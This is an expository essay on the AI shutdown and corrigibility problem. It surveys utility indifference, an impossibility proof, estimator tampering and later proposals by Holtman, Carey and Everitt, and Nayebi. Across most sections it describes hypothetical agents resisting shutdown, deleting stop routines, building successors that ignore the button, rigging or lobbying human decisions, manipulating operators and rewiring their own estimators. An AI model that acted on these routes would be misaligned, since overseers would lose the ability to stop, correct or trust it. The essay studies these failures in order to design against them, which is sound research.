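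Simple forms of indifference give the AI a reason to rig the choice. Suppose designers compensate the AI so that when people choose v, it gets the value it would have expected if they had chosen u. After the rigging, people choose u only when the AI has won, so the AI expects 1 whichever they choose. Designers could instead cancel only the change in probabilities, by counting the two choices as equally likely whatever the AI does. The AI then expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

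Stratified indifference sorts the worlds by which utility people would have chosen if the AI had taken a default action, and scores each world by that utility even if people end up choosing the other one. In the half of the worlds where they would have chosen u, rigging leaves u at an average of 0.1, because the AI still wins one time in ten. In the half where they would have chosen v, a win under rigging makes people choose u, so the money goes to u and v stays at 0.5. The AI expects 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 from rigging, and does not interfere with people's choice.

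| Method | Leaves the choice alone | Rigs the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Makes v worth as much as u | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cancels the change in probabilities | 0.325 | 0.75 |
| Stratified indifference | 0.325 | 0.3 |

Armstrong stresses that the final chances and values do not make the rigging objectionable. A different action could raise u to 1 and set v to 0.5, while the chance that people choose u falls to 0.1 for unrelated reasons. The chances and values would be the same as after the rigging, but the stratified value would be 0.75, because u is worth 1 even in the worlds where people reject it. The AI would have brought about a real improvement, and it would get credit for that under this method.

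This design has much the same drawback as the policy counterfactual. The AI has an incentive to learn what people would have chosen after the default action, but no particular incentive to preserve the means by which they choose. Armstrong agreed with a commenter's description of what this implies for shutdown. Patient people would never switch off an AI that does nothing, while impatient people would. The AI tries to find out which kind it is dealing with and shuts down only for the impatient ones, so it will sometimes ignore a shutdown signal. The same commenter pointed out that an indifference method based on causal intervention isn't vulnerable to the lottery trick, and Armstrong withdrew a remark in his post that had suggested otherwise.

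### Two conditions that conflict

Interventions and random events both stop the coin trick, but leave an agent that makes bad bets about its own button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives a general reason for this. It takes a base utility and an event such as shutdown, and considers two conditions that designers would probably like an agent to meet:

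- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected base utility.
- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected base utility than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, even if the two actions make the event more or less likely.

Weak indifference means the agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a shutdown. The proof shows that an agent can't always meet both conditions unless its preferences are circular.

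Northland and Southland are at war, and one of them will win. The agent can bet on which country wins but should be indifferent to the result. It has to send its bet by courier to one of the two countries. The courier is a peacemaker who will probably persuade whichever king he visits to surrender. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
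|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose the courier is initially going to Northland with a bet on Northland. Changing the bet to Southland raises expected utility from 0.1 to 0.8 without affecting the odds of the war, so under sane pure bets the agent changes it. Sending the new bet to Southland instead of Northland saves the fee whoever wins, so under weak indifference the agent redirects the courier, even though Southland will then probably lose. With the courier going to Southland, a bet on Northland has an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for a bet on Southland, so the agent changes its bet again. Sending this bet to Northland saves the fee whoever wins, so the agent redirects the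 courier and returns to its initial choices.

One can construct such a circle for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes, so a designer who wants to avoid circular preferences must give up one of the two conditions in at least some cases.

An ordinary maximiser of u_N always makes sane bets, but it disables its off switch, so giving up weak indifference altogether brings back the original problem. The construction of Soares and colleagues gives up sane pure bets instead. Suppose an agent built this way wants paperclips, and someone offers it a bet in a sealed container that nobody will open until long after the programmers have decided whether to press the button. The bet creates one paperclip if they didn't press it and destroys a million if they did. The agent accepts the bet however likely a press is.

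This looks like the better condition to give up, since a designer might keep an agent away from bookmakers, but bets on the button needn't look like bets, as a commenter showed by translating the war into a shutdown problem. An agent is betting on whether it will be shut down when it chooses between building factories and laboratories, which someone would have to wind down carefully after a shutdown, and sticking to work it can drop at any moment. An indifferent agent builds the factories even if it expects a shutdown tomorrow.

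The same commenter thought that designers shouldn't want sane pure bets anyway. For example, an AI that uses medicine to make people more intelligent could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence faster but also rewrites people's values so that they never want to switch it off. A shutdown is very unlikely in either case, so an agent that makes sane pure bets releases the virus. This is a good objection to u_N, but dropping the condition as Armstrong does wouldn't help. An agent that considers only the worlds where the button isn't pressed also prefers the virus, because the virus does best in those worlds.

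The commenter's own suggestion was to give the shutdown utility some weight from the start. The agent would choose the action a that maximises

λ_N × E(u_N | do(a), do(no press)) + λ_S × E(u_S | do(a), do(press)),

with fixed weights λ_N and λ_S that reflect how worried the designers are. The virus might then lose because it would make a safe shutdown impossible. The commenter described the idea as half-baked, and didn't know whether an agent able to modify itself would keep it.

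The impossibility proof ends with the advice to look for agents that break one or both conditions in clear and limited ways. For example, an agent could leave some pairs of options unranked, as in some later proposals.

### Has anyone solved the narrow problem?

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025) is a LessWrong post that reproduces passages from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper. The passages discuss how to build an AI with a button that switches it from one utility function, U1, to another, U2. An imaginary computer scientist makes a series of suggestions, ending with an unspecified "some other clever idea". The reply is that this idea amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI would terrify its users into pressing the button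 after every setback, so that setbacks and presses go together. At several workshops, MIRI put the problem to mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and none of them found a really good answer. According to the passages, an answer may still exist, because the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory.

One commenter on the post thought of a solution within minutes, then discovered that it was Armstrong's utility indifference combined with a known fix for the problem of managing the news. The commenter thinks this fully solves the narrow problem, because the AI can switch between U1 and U2 at any moment and never has a reason to control the button. Since Soares took part in the original discussion, the commenter wondered why the book's material still treats the problem as open. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky seems to have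 replied on the thread.

The commenter appears to be right about the objection in the text. An AI that terrifies its users after a setback is using the coin trick, which works only if its credit after a press ignores the setback. Under the repaired rule, the credit is lower after a setback, so the AI gains nothing by scaring anyone. It would still make bad bets on the button, as the impossibility proof leads one to expect. In the commenter's example of Bob walking around London, suppose someone offers Bob £1 if Alice doesn't press her button, but he must pay £1,000 if she does. If the bet counts towards the reward that the rules protect, he should take it, because the rules will compensate him for the loss.

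MIRI's text also includes requirements that the commenter does not claim to have met. An AI that can edit its own code should leave the switching code alone, and it should install the same button in any other AI it builds. Soares and Yudkowsky now regret presenting the problem as one about shutdown. They regard the button as the simplest case of an AI that learns what to want by observing people. Such an AI might remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences, or manipulate people into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy. It might also work out in advance what it would eventually learn, and then ignore people who say they made a mistake.

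Other commenters questioned how much failures in such small models show. One argued that justifying MIRI's confidence would take some twenty papers like the 2015 one, each weakening the assumptions in a different way and listing the ways round any impossibility theorem. Another said that the paper considers only expected utility maximisers and that the arguments for this restriction are weak. A commenter on the other side answered that expected utility is still the best theory of rational agents available, and that it predicts a bad outcome here. A further commenter asked what Soares and Yudkowsky make of a proposal by the researcher John Wentworth that uses interventions in place of conditional probabilities. Wentworth argues that it avoids the problem, though at first sight it resembles the clever ideas the text dismisses.

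## Whether the replaced utility survives self-modification

An agent that can rewrite its own code or build other agents may be able to undo any safety property its designers gave it. *Understanding Trust*, a paper on which properties of an agent persist over time, argues that a highly intelligent system must start with the right properties and also have no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by rewriting itself or by manipulating people.

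Self-modification raises three separate questions for an agent with Armstrong's substituted utility: whether the agent keeps the utility, whether the agents it builds obey the shutdown button, and whether it leaves alone its expectation estimator, the part that computes probabilities and expected utilities. A design can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

### Keeping the utility

Suppose the chess robot's programmers leave its goal alone and add a routine that halts it when someone presses the button. The rest of the program still searches for ways to win games. If the robot understands its own code well enough, it sees that the routine will make it win fewer games, so it deletes the routine, possibly hiding the fact that the button no longer works. An article on utility indifference in the online encyclopedia Arbital calls such a program reflectively inconsistent, meaning that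 it would rewrite itself if it could, because one part of it works against the goal the rest pursues.

Some learning agents tolerate an added shutdown routine, but only because they can't foresee what it does. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that people can interrupt by forcing them to do nothing for a few rounds. One common type, the Q-learner, values each situation as if it will always take the best action from there, so interruptions don't teach it to avoid the situations where they happen. Another type, Sarsa, learns from the actions it actually takes and may come to avoid those situations, though programmers can easily correct this. According to the Arbital article, these results depend on a lack of foresight that a generally intelligent agent probably wouldn't have. The agents in the study also can't modify themselves.

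The alternative is to change the goal, so that the agent wants to shut down after the button is pressed. Such an agent has a reason to keep its shutdown routine, and would write one if it found it had none. Armstrong's construction takes this approach, changing only the utility function. He argues in *AI indifference through utility manipulation* that self-improvement will not inevitably discard the substituted utility, because the agent is still an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

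A self-improving agent might still replace its utility function, if it judges that running a different one would serve its present goal better. Armstrong dealt with this in 2010 by treating his modification as a filter, F, which turns any utility u into an indifferent one, F(u). Applying the filter a second time changes nothing:

F(F(u)) = F(u).

After one application, each group of worlds has the same average utility with the event X as without it, so a second application subtracts and adds the same number, leaving the utility unchanged. In the earlier detonation example, the first application raises the value of being destroyed from 0 to 8, and the second would subtract 8 and add 8.

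Any utility that the filter leaves unchanged is indifferent to X, so an agent that only moves from one such utility to another stays indifferent however often it rewrites its goal. Armstrong thinks the agent is likely to do this. When it considers a new utility, the filtered version should serve its current goals at least as well as the unfiltered one, so it has no evident reason to drop the filter.

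In the detonation example, the agent even has a reason to keep its filtered utility. If it went back to its base utility, it would give up 1 unit of utility to make the detonation less likely. Under the filtered utility, that future is worth 7 and staying unchanged is worth 8, so an indifferent agent doesn't want to become one that wastes resources on fighting the detonator.

Armstrong warns that an AI will not automatically keep an indifferent utility when it modifies itself. Another agent might swear to blow up every AI with such a utility, which would give the AI a strong reason to change its own. The AI might also undermine the filter without removing it. The filter changes only the values of worlds where the random event takes place, whatever its outcome, so the AI could raise the value it gives to a revolt in all other worlds and the filter would leave the new utility unchanged. He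 adds in the informal post that indifference is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, because indifferent AIs have weaknesses that others lack. For example, they don't defend themselves against the explosives. He hopes that designers could keep the filter in one central, easily checked piece of code, so that an AI would find it hard to drop the filter unnoticed.

One reader of the post thought that indifference was "completely unstable". The reader expected the agent to try a version of the coin trick, in which it dies whenever its lottery ticket loses. An indifferent agent gains nothing by dying once the ticket has lost, so the reader argued that it would rewrite itself in advance into one that was sure to carry out the plan. The reader withdrew the objection after Armstrong explained that, under his construction, the agent gains nothing from the trick.

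In the same discussion, Armstrong rejected the simpler idea of keeping the agent indifferent by changing its utility function every time it learns something. Its preferences would then shift predictably, and anyone who controlled what it learned could repeatedly sell it things and buy them back for less. A self-improving agent would remove this weakness at the first opportunity. Until then, it might ignore certain information if that was the easiest way to protect its current goals.

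Another reader answered that the function doesn't have to change. It can contain a fixed rule that being stopped is worth as much as carrying on, and only the number the rule produces varies. Armstrong agreed that they had misunderstood each other, but pointed out that the rule has to compare worlds with a shared history, or new information will destroy the agent's indifference to being stopped.

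Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found a more serious difficulty, which the Arbital article reports. The amount added to the shutdown utility after a press, θ, is the most the agent could expect under its base utility minus the most it could expect under the shutdown utility. θ changes as the agent makes choices. If the agent judges its future by today's θ, it has a reason to rewrite its later selves, because they will use a different one. The designers can avoid this by having the agent judge each future by the θ it will use then. But then any action that would make a shutdown go badly also raises θ by enough to offset the damage. The agent therefore behaves as if the shutdown utility did not exist, and has no reason to keep its shutdown routine.

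### Building successors that obey the button

Soares and colleagues prove that the same kind of failure occurs in their two-action model. They imagine an agent at the start of a construction project, writing the software that will control the heavy machinery. The agent can include a command that safely halts the machines when someone presses the shutdown button. Including the command takes a little time and computing power, which lowers the base utility u_N. Omitting it would be disastrous under the shutdown utility u_S, because the machines would keep running after someone pressed the button.

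Suppose machinery without a stop command is worth 10 under u_N and −1000 under u_S, and machinery with a stop command is worth 9 under u_N and 0 under u_S. After the button is pressed, the agent also receives the correction f.

| | No stop command | Stop command |
|---|---|---|
| u_N if nobody presses the button | 10 | 9 |
| u_S if somebody does | −1000 | 0 |
| Correction f | 10 − (−1000) = 1010 | 9 − 0 = 9 |
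| **Substituted utility without a press** | **10** | **9** |
| **Substituted utility after a press** | −1000 + 1010 = **10** | 0 + 9 = **9** |

The agent compares 10 with 9 and omits the stop command. Theorem 6 states that, in general, the agent prefers whichever of two actions is better under u_N, no matter how small the advantage or how much worse the action is under u_S. It would omit the stop command to gain a thousandth of a unit under u_N even if this lost a million units under u_S.

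The agent leaves out the stop command because the correction compensates it for any loss under u_S. Without the correction, the agent would install the command whenever the chance of a press was more than about one in a thousand, since the possible loss of 1000 would then outweigh the certain gain of 1 from leaving it out. But it would also value a press at 0 and no press at 9, so it would try to stop anyone from pressing the button.

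The result also follows from Theorem 5, because a maximiser of u_N that acts as if nobody will press the button has no use for a stop command and would not give up any utility for one. Intervening on the button removes the coin trick but doesn't help here, since the machinery is still worth 10 without the stop command and 9 with it.

The theorem also applies to changes the agent makes to its own code, because a rewritten version of the agent is a successor. The robot deletes its shutdown routine if doing so would free memory it could use for chess. The reward for shutting down in u_S was supposed to make the robot keep the routine, but the correction cancels that reward when the robot decides what to keep.

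This is compatible with what Armstrong expected of his filter. The filtered agent has a reason not to build a successor that resists the button, because resisting uses resources, but it is satisfied with one that ignores the button. Such a successor is less of a problem for Armstrong's explosives, which destroy the AI whether or not it runs a shutdown routine. But a button that works by signalling the agent to stop is useless if the agent's successors ignore the signal.

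Soares and colleagues remark that Armstrong's own version of indifference, in which a random event very rarely blocks the signal, avoids this failure, though it still leads to bad bets. They don't explain how, and it is hard to see why it would. If u_N is the old goal and u_S the new one, Armstrong's compensatory term gives the machinery without a stop command a value of −1000 + 10 + 1000 = 10, and the machinery with one a value of 0 + 9 − 0 = 9, as before.

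Armstrong acknowledged in a footnote to his 2015 paper that the agent might have no motive to preserve the machinery that updates its values, or could create subagents without it. He thought that a small tweak to the framework might solve this, but did not give one. A commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference* worked through the extreme case, where the agent only builds a subagent and then goes dormant. The agent then chooses its subagent exactly as a maximiser of u would if it believed that the signal was going to fail, so the subagent need not respond to the signal.

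Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much can depend on a tiny loss or gain. In his model, a human who knows the true reward function gives orders to a machine, which has to infer part of the function from them. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error. In half of these cases, the faulty machine ignores the human's order and causes a loss of 50. The average loss from this is 2.5, and the human can gain at most 2, so it would be better not to switch the machine on.

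A shutdown routine that the machine always obeys makes the game worth playing again. The human orders the safe action, which earns 1 if the machine is working properly. If the machine does something else, the human orders a shutdown, which earns 0. The average payoff is 0.9. But this approach fails if the machine can avoid the state where the button works.

Carey then tries a form of utility indifference he calls very naive, in which the machine gets as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on once it reached the button. If the detour yields slightly less utility than the direct route, the machine goes past the button and the human can shut it down. If the detour yields slightly more, for instance because the machine can reuse the button's parts, it takes the detour and causes the loss of 50. The detour can also represent the machine removing the parts of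 itself that carry out a shutdown, so Carey concludes that this form of indifference doesn't preserve the shutdown property in subagents either.

He considers making the machine exactly indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown, but its choice is then often undefined. If it breaks ties by doing what the human says, it has to defer to the human whenever its actions affect the chance of a shutdown, which leaves little point in giving it autonomy. He leaves the problem unsolved.

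Soares and colleagues think that Theorem 6 will be harder to get around than the coin trick, because the refund is central to how indifference works. They see a tension between requiring successors to obey the button and requiring the agent to otherwise maximise u_N. Installing a stop command takes resources, so an agent that installs one isn't simply maximising u_N. There must be a limit on the resources it will use for this, because otherwise it might devote enormous amounts to repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Later proposals try to protect successors by giving the shutdown utility some weight of its own.

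### Leaving the expectation estimator alone

The agent itself calculates both expectations in the compensatory term, E(u | no change) − E(v | change), using whatever estimator it has when its goal changes. In *Double Corrigibility*, Armstrong points out that the agent therefore has a reason to tamper with the estimator before the change.

Suppose the agent honestly expects 6 from keeping its old goal and 4 from pursuing the new one. Its compensation is 6 − 4 = 2. If it first rewires its estimator to give 9 and 1, its compensation is 9 − 1 = 8.

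| | Honest estimator | Rewired estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the old goal | 6 | 9 |
| Estimate for the new goal | 4 | 1 |
| Compensation | 2 | 8 |
| What the agent honestly expects from the new goal | 4 | 4 |
| **Total if the goal changes** | **6** | **12** |

With an honest estimator, the agent expects 6 whether or not its goal changes. If it can rewire the estimator, it expects 12 from a change, so it is no longer indifferent and would give up almost 6 units to bring one about, even though the formula is unchanged. The proof of Theorem 4.1 does not account for this because it uses the same estimator throughout. In the proof, the value the agent expects from v cancels the amount deducted for v, but here the agent expects 4 and the formula deducts only 1.

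After the rewiring, the agent is again indifferent to whether its goal changes. By its new estimates, it expects 9 if its goal stays the same and 1 + 8 = 9 if its goal changes. Asking a rewired agent whether it wants its goal changed would therefore not reveal the rewiring.

Armstrong expects the agent to distort its estimator somewhat but not ruin it, because the agent will have to use it for later decisions. *Example of double indifference* gives a simple case in which a coin will come up heads or tails. The agent's present goal is worth 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and its programmers are about to give it the opposite goal. If it believes the coin is fair, both goals are worth 0.5 and it gets no compensation. If it makes itself certain of heads, it expects 1 from the old goal and 0 from the new one, so it gets 1 in compensation. Armstrong then offers it a favourable bet on tails, which it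 will turn down if it is certain of heads. With the numbers he chooses, the agent still damages its estimator, because the compensation is worth more than the bet.

### Compensating for changes to the estimator

Armstrong's remedy is to use indifference a second time. Let ρ be the agent's present estimator, ρ′ one that it could change to, and C the sum of all its compensatory terms. Whenever the agent does something that changes ρ to ρ′, it also receives

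E_ρ(C | ρ stays) − E_ρ(C | ρ becomes ρ′).

The old estimator computes both expectations before the agent tampers with it. In the example, it predicts compensation of 2 if the agent leaves it alone and 8 if the agent rewires it, so the extra term is 2 − 8 = −6. This reduces the total after rewiring from 12 to 6, and the agent gains nothing by rewiring.

Since almost anything an agent does might affect its estimator indirectly, it has to include this term in every decision. It chooses the action a that maximises

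E_ρ(u | a) + the sum over all ρ′ of P_ρ(ρ becomes ρ′ | a) × [E_ρ(C | ρ stays) − E_ρ(C | ρ becomes ρ′)].

To calculate this, the agent must predict what its present estimator would output when the goal changes, and what every possible replacement would output. In Armstrong's loose wording, the estimator has to be able to "say sensible things about itself" and about the others. This is demanding, because an estimator that could perfectly predict a better one would already be as good. If the predictions are wrong, the agent may receive some unintended compensation, but it can't plan for a gain it doesn't foresee. The sum C must also be finite, which Armstrong expects in practice but can guarantee only if the utilities are bounded and the agent discounts the future.

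The extra term must not cancel every effect of a new estimator, because a more accurate estimator leads to better decisions and designers want the agent to adopt it. In *Double indifference is better indifference*, Armstrong therefore rejects a formula that would compensate the agent for the whole change. He instead derives one that adjusts only the compensatory terms, replacing the compensation the agent expects to receive in future with the amounts its present estimator would have given.

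The coin example shows that this can work. If the agent has no decisions left to make, it no longer cares which estimator it has. If someone will offer it the bet on tails, it protects its belief that the coin is fair, because it needs that belief to take the bet. If it can adopt an estimator that usually predicts the coin correctly, it does so, even if the new estimator is biased.

The example also exposes a loophole. Suppose the agent makes itself certain of heads early on, knowing that it will change back before the programmers change its goal. It loses nothing by the first step, since it will have an honest estimator when the compensation is calculated. But when it undoes its own change, the extra term gives it 1 to compensate for an apparent sacrifice, because an agent certain of heads would have received 1 and one that thinks the coin is fair will receive 0.

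Armstrong closes the loophole by subtracting from each extra term all the extra terms the agent expects to receive later. The definition is recursive but not circular, because each term depends only on later ones. A commenter asked whether this might require "triple corrigibility" when one estimator doesn't accept another's estimates as correct. Armstrong replied that he wasn't assuming estimators accept each other's estimates, and that everything would be much simpler if he could.

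The agent doesn't need a second layer if its estimators are what Armstrong calls sequentially unbiased, meaning that the agent always expects its later estimates to equal its current one on average. Armstrong shows that the original compensatory term is enough in this case, leaving aside whether some of the sums converge. For example, an agent that now estimates 6 might learn something tomorrow that changes its estimate to 9 or 3, with equal probability. The average is still 6, so the agent can't expect to gain compensation by learning. Deliberate rewiring is different because the agent knows in advance that the estimate will go up.

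Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the issue in their 2017 paper by assuming that the agent knows the true model of its world and uses it. They say that if the agent's model differs from the true one, designers must define the indifference methods in terms of the agent's model. They don't consider an agent that changes its model to increase its reward.

In a comment on *Double Corrigibility*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called modifying utility functions this way "at best plan C". His plan A was an AI that accepts correction because it is uncertain about human values and its own reasoning. His plan B was an AI that satisfies people's short-term preferences, including their preference that it follow instructions. Armstrong didn't disagree, but replied that the better people understand these things, the less they need such modifications, and vice versa.

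### Utilities defined by the agent's own estimates

Armstrong calls a utility a "pseudo-utility" if it depends partly on the agent's own expectation estimator and not only on facts about the world. For example, a robot has a pseudo-utility if its utility depends on the number of chess games it would have expected to win if nobody had changed its goal, and not only on the number it wins. In *True answers from AI*, he writes that he had always been uncomfortable with designs that use pseudo-utilities, because they are "likely to be unstable under self-improvement".

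The tampering described above is one reason to expect this. An agent can raise its pseudo-utility by changing itself, whereas raising an ordinary utility requires changing the world. Another reason is that self-improvement alters the estimator even if the agent isn't trying to cheat. Each time the agent gets better at predicting, its pseudo-utility may assign new values to the same outcomes, so the agent and its improved successor can disagree about what is worth doing. The agent then has a reason to lock in the values beforehand, or to build a successor with a different goal.

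According to *Closest stable alternative preferences*, agents with unstable preferences are, in general, likely to make them stable over time, by rewriting themselves or creating subagents. The incentive grows with the number of related decisions: an agent that makes a single decision has no need to become a consistent maximiser, while one that makes trillions has a strong incentive to.

Whether Armstrong's construction is a pseudo-utility depends on who does the calculation and when. In the 2010 version, the averages use the probabilities the agent assigns at the beginning. If someone could calculate them all at that point, they would have a fixed list with one value for every possible world, and later changes to the estimator would not affect it. The argument that the agent will keep its filter is strongest for such a list. But Armstrong expected the AI to refine the sorting as it went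 along. The 2015 version for changing goals uses the agent's own expectations at the moment of the change, so the agent has an incentive to tamper from the start.

Armstrong's honest-report design for boxed agents avoids pseudo-utilities by basing the agent's reward on facts about the world, never on the agent's estimates.

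## Later proposals: balancing terms, ranked utilities and incomplete preferences

An indifferent agent has no reason to build successors that obey the shutdown button, as Theorem 6 showed. It also has no reason to tell people what they need to know to decide whether to press the button. Most later proposals try to fix at least one of these problems.

### Holtman's balancing term

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2020, first released in 2019) kept Armstrong's idea of compensation but changed how the agent calculates it. In this model, the agent acts many times and receives a reward after each step. One reward function, R_N, takes the place of the base utility and applies until someone presses the button. Another, R_S, takes the place of the shutdown utility and applies afterwards.

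Let V_N(x) be the total reward that a maximiser of R_N could expect from state x onwards, with later rewards discounted, and let V_S(x) be the same total for a maximiser of R_S. The modified reward is

R = R_N before the press,
R = R_S + V_N(x) − V_S(x) in the first step after it,
R = R_S in every later step.

The difference V_N(x) − V_S(x) is the balancing term. In Holtman's example, an agent runs a car factory and can build ten cars per step. A petrol car is worth 2 before the button is pressed and −2 after, because a press means people have decided to stop making petrol cars. An electric car is always worth 1. If the factory runs forever and each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, V_N is 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 and V_S is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. After a press, the agent expects 100 from electric cars and 100 from the balancing term. The total of 200 is what it would have got from petrol cars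 if nobody had pressed the button.

Holtman simulated the factory for 25 steps. People press the button after step six unless the agent lobbies them. The agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without the balancing term, it lobbied for delay, and when each act of lobbying delayed the press by two steps, the button was never pressed. With the balancing term, it didn't lobby at any of the five lobbying strengths Holtman compared, which ranged from 0.2 to 5 steps per act. It built petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards.

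The term also avoids the worst effect of the coin trick. Soares and colleagues had the agent look back to before the press and condition on there being no press, but Holtman's agent starts from its state just after the press, which already includes any bet it has lost. In the simulated version of the trick, the agent can bet a step's production at double or nothing, and a mechanical arm presses the button if it loses. The agent of Soares and colleagues takes the bet even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent takes it only if the odds are at least even, as it would without the arm. However, it is indifferent to building the arm if that takes no resources, so it can still cause a press, which the third requirement forbids. Holtman's remedy is to ensure that building the arm takes some resources and that the agent can place the same bet without it.

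### New machines and sub-agents

An advanced agent may build devices that nobody foresaw, so a proof can't rely on a list of them. Holtman instead defines an action as any sequence of commands that the agent could send to any device that might ever exist. Commands to a device that doesn't exist have no effect. Building a crane or a sub-agent then changes the world so that certain commands start to work, and the proof needs no special rules for it.

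Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly like a maximiser of R_N before the press and like a maximiser of R_S after it. The proof assumes that one of the agent's best actions always leaves its reward function intact. It also assumes that neither the rewards nor the physics of the world depend on which reward function the agent stores.

The agent can change the stored function, which is part of the simulated world, but it has a reason not to. Suppose it rewrites R_S so that its later self keeps making petrol cars after the button is pressed. Its present function values those cars at −20 per step, or −200 in total. The balancing term is still 100, because it deducts what a faithful maximiser of R_S would have scored. The total after a press is therefore −100 instead of 200, so the agent does not change R_S.

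This protects the agent's goal but not its tools. In another simulation, a fault at step 10 will stop the factory from making electric cars, and the agent can prevent it at step 3 by giving up one car. It doesn't, because without electric cars V_S falls and the balancing term rises to match, which is another instance of Theorem 6. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 for every step before the press in which V_S is below a small threshold. The same penalty applies in the imagined future used to calculate V_N, so the agent can't escape it by changing the time of the press. With the penalty, the agent prevents the fault. It also gives a second assembly line to a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal, whereas without the penalty it is indifferent to whether the sub-agent obeys.

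The penalty would also fix the problem in the construction machinery example that Soares and colleagues used to illustrate Theorem 6. Machinery with no stop command was worth −1000 under the shutdown utility, so the agent would no longer leave out the command to save one unit.

The penalty only works if the harm affects R_S. In the factory, R_S counts finished cars, so a sub-agent that builds petrol engines can run forever without affecting it. Holtman expects advanced agents to want control over their sub-agents, since they may need to give them new tasks, and assumes this is enough to meet the fourth requirement. That is a strong assumption, because even if the agent can stop the engine builder, R_S gives it no reason to do so after a press.

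Holtman found a further problem while trying to do without the assumption about physics. The agent could build a device that reads its stored function and halts the factory if that function is R_S alone. The agent actually stores all of R, so the device never acts. But V_S is calculated as if the agent stored only R_S, in which case the device would stop all production. V_S therefore falls from 100 to 0, the balancing term rises to 200, and a press is now worth 300, so the agent lobbies for an early press. A revised balancing term prevents this because it is calculated for an agent that pursues R_S but still stores all of R, so the device would not halt the factory.

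The agent will also give up its corrigibility if it is offered enough in return. Holtman imagines a magical cat that offers the agent petrol cars for deleting its balancing term. Six cars are enough, and the agent then starts lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the number of cars needed to about 5,000, but an agent that faces such a penalty may devote a lot of resources to guarding against freak accidents, or give in to anyone who threatens to tamper with it.

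The most serious objection is that the model places most of the agent outside the world it acts on. The agent can alter its reward function, but nothing can alter the machinery that predicts the future and calculates V_N and V_S. Holtman acknowledges this and thinks the same kind of proof would work with more of the machinery inside the world. But the current proof assumes that the agent cannot tamper with its expectation estimator. Armstrong worried that an agent would do so to inflate a difference between two of its own estimates, and the balancing term is such a difference.

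### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer a way to compare such designs. They judge an agent by its behaviour and by what happens to the human, whatever its utility function. Let U be the human's true utility, with 0 as a neutral level. The agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human asks for a shutdown, the agent and all its sub-agents shut down. This must hold even if the request comes in a situation where the human would not normally make one.
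- Vigilance: the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what the human can see, stopping would be better than carrying on. The agent must behave in a way that ensures this.
- Caution: if the agent shuts down, the human's expected utility is at least 0. This stops the agent from making itself indispensable.

They prove that an agent that meets all three conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. But the conditions don't exclude all manipulation. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the good outweighs the harm.

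| Method | What the agent maximises | What it achieves | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The base utility plus compensation after a request | All three conditions, but obedience only in situations that actually arise | Indifference makes the human vigilant; the agent can still obey whatever it did earlier; shutting down is never harmful |
| Causal indifference | The base utility if nobody asks for a shutdown, plus the shutdown utility if somebody does | All three conditions | The best policy keeps the human vigilant and is cautious; obeying is possible |
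| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The human's utility, which it must infer | It shuts down when it should, though not necessarily because someone asked | It learns the human's values exactly, knows what the human sees, and can control its own shutdown |
| Constrained optimisation | Any utility, within the three conditions | All three conditions | The designers can specify the conditions, two of which depend on the human's true utility |

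Jessica Taylor proposed causal indifference in 2016. It is the weighted sum that a LessWrong commenter later called half-baked, with both weights equal to 1. The agent gives the cases with and without a button press equal weight regardless of the real chance of a press, so it gains nothing by changing that chance. Unlike an agent with Armstrong's compensation, it also cares how a shutdown would go. In the construction machinery example, leaving out the stop command is worth 10 − 1000 = −990 and including it is worth 9 + 0 = 9, so the agent includes it. The drawback is that the agent prepares for a shutdown just as carefully even when one is almost impossible.

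Neither form of indifference makes the agent honest. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that can manipulate its operator and gains a little base utility by doing so. Half the time, the operator would be better off shutting the agent down, but a misled operator may not ask it to shut down. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator and then obey whatever request comes. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down immediately.

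Carey and Everitt place Holtman's design in the utility indifference family. Their result for that family has little bearing on its successors, because the version they analyse has no penalty like Holtman's. But the example of manipulation still applies, since Holtman's agent also maximises its base reward until the button is pressed and will mislead people if doing so increases that reward.

Carey and Everitt's own method is constrained optimisation. They acknowledge that designers would need the human's true utility function to state what vigilance and caution require, and that designers who had it could simply tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest that designers might approximate these requirements by having AI advisers debate a plan, or by penalising actions that are hard to reverse.

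### Nayebi's ranked utilities

A design can also make honesty part of the goal. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper published in February 2026, gives the agent five utilities in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for the human's answer, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
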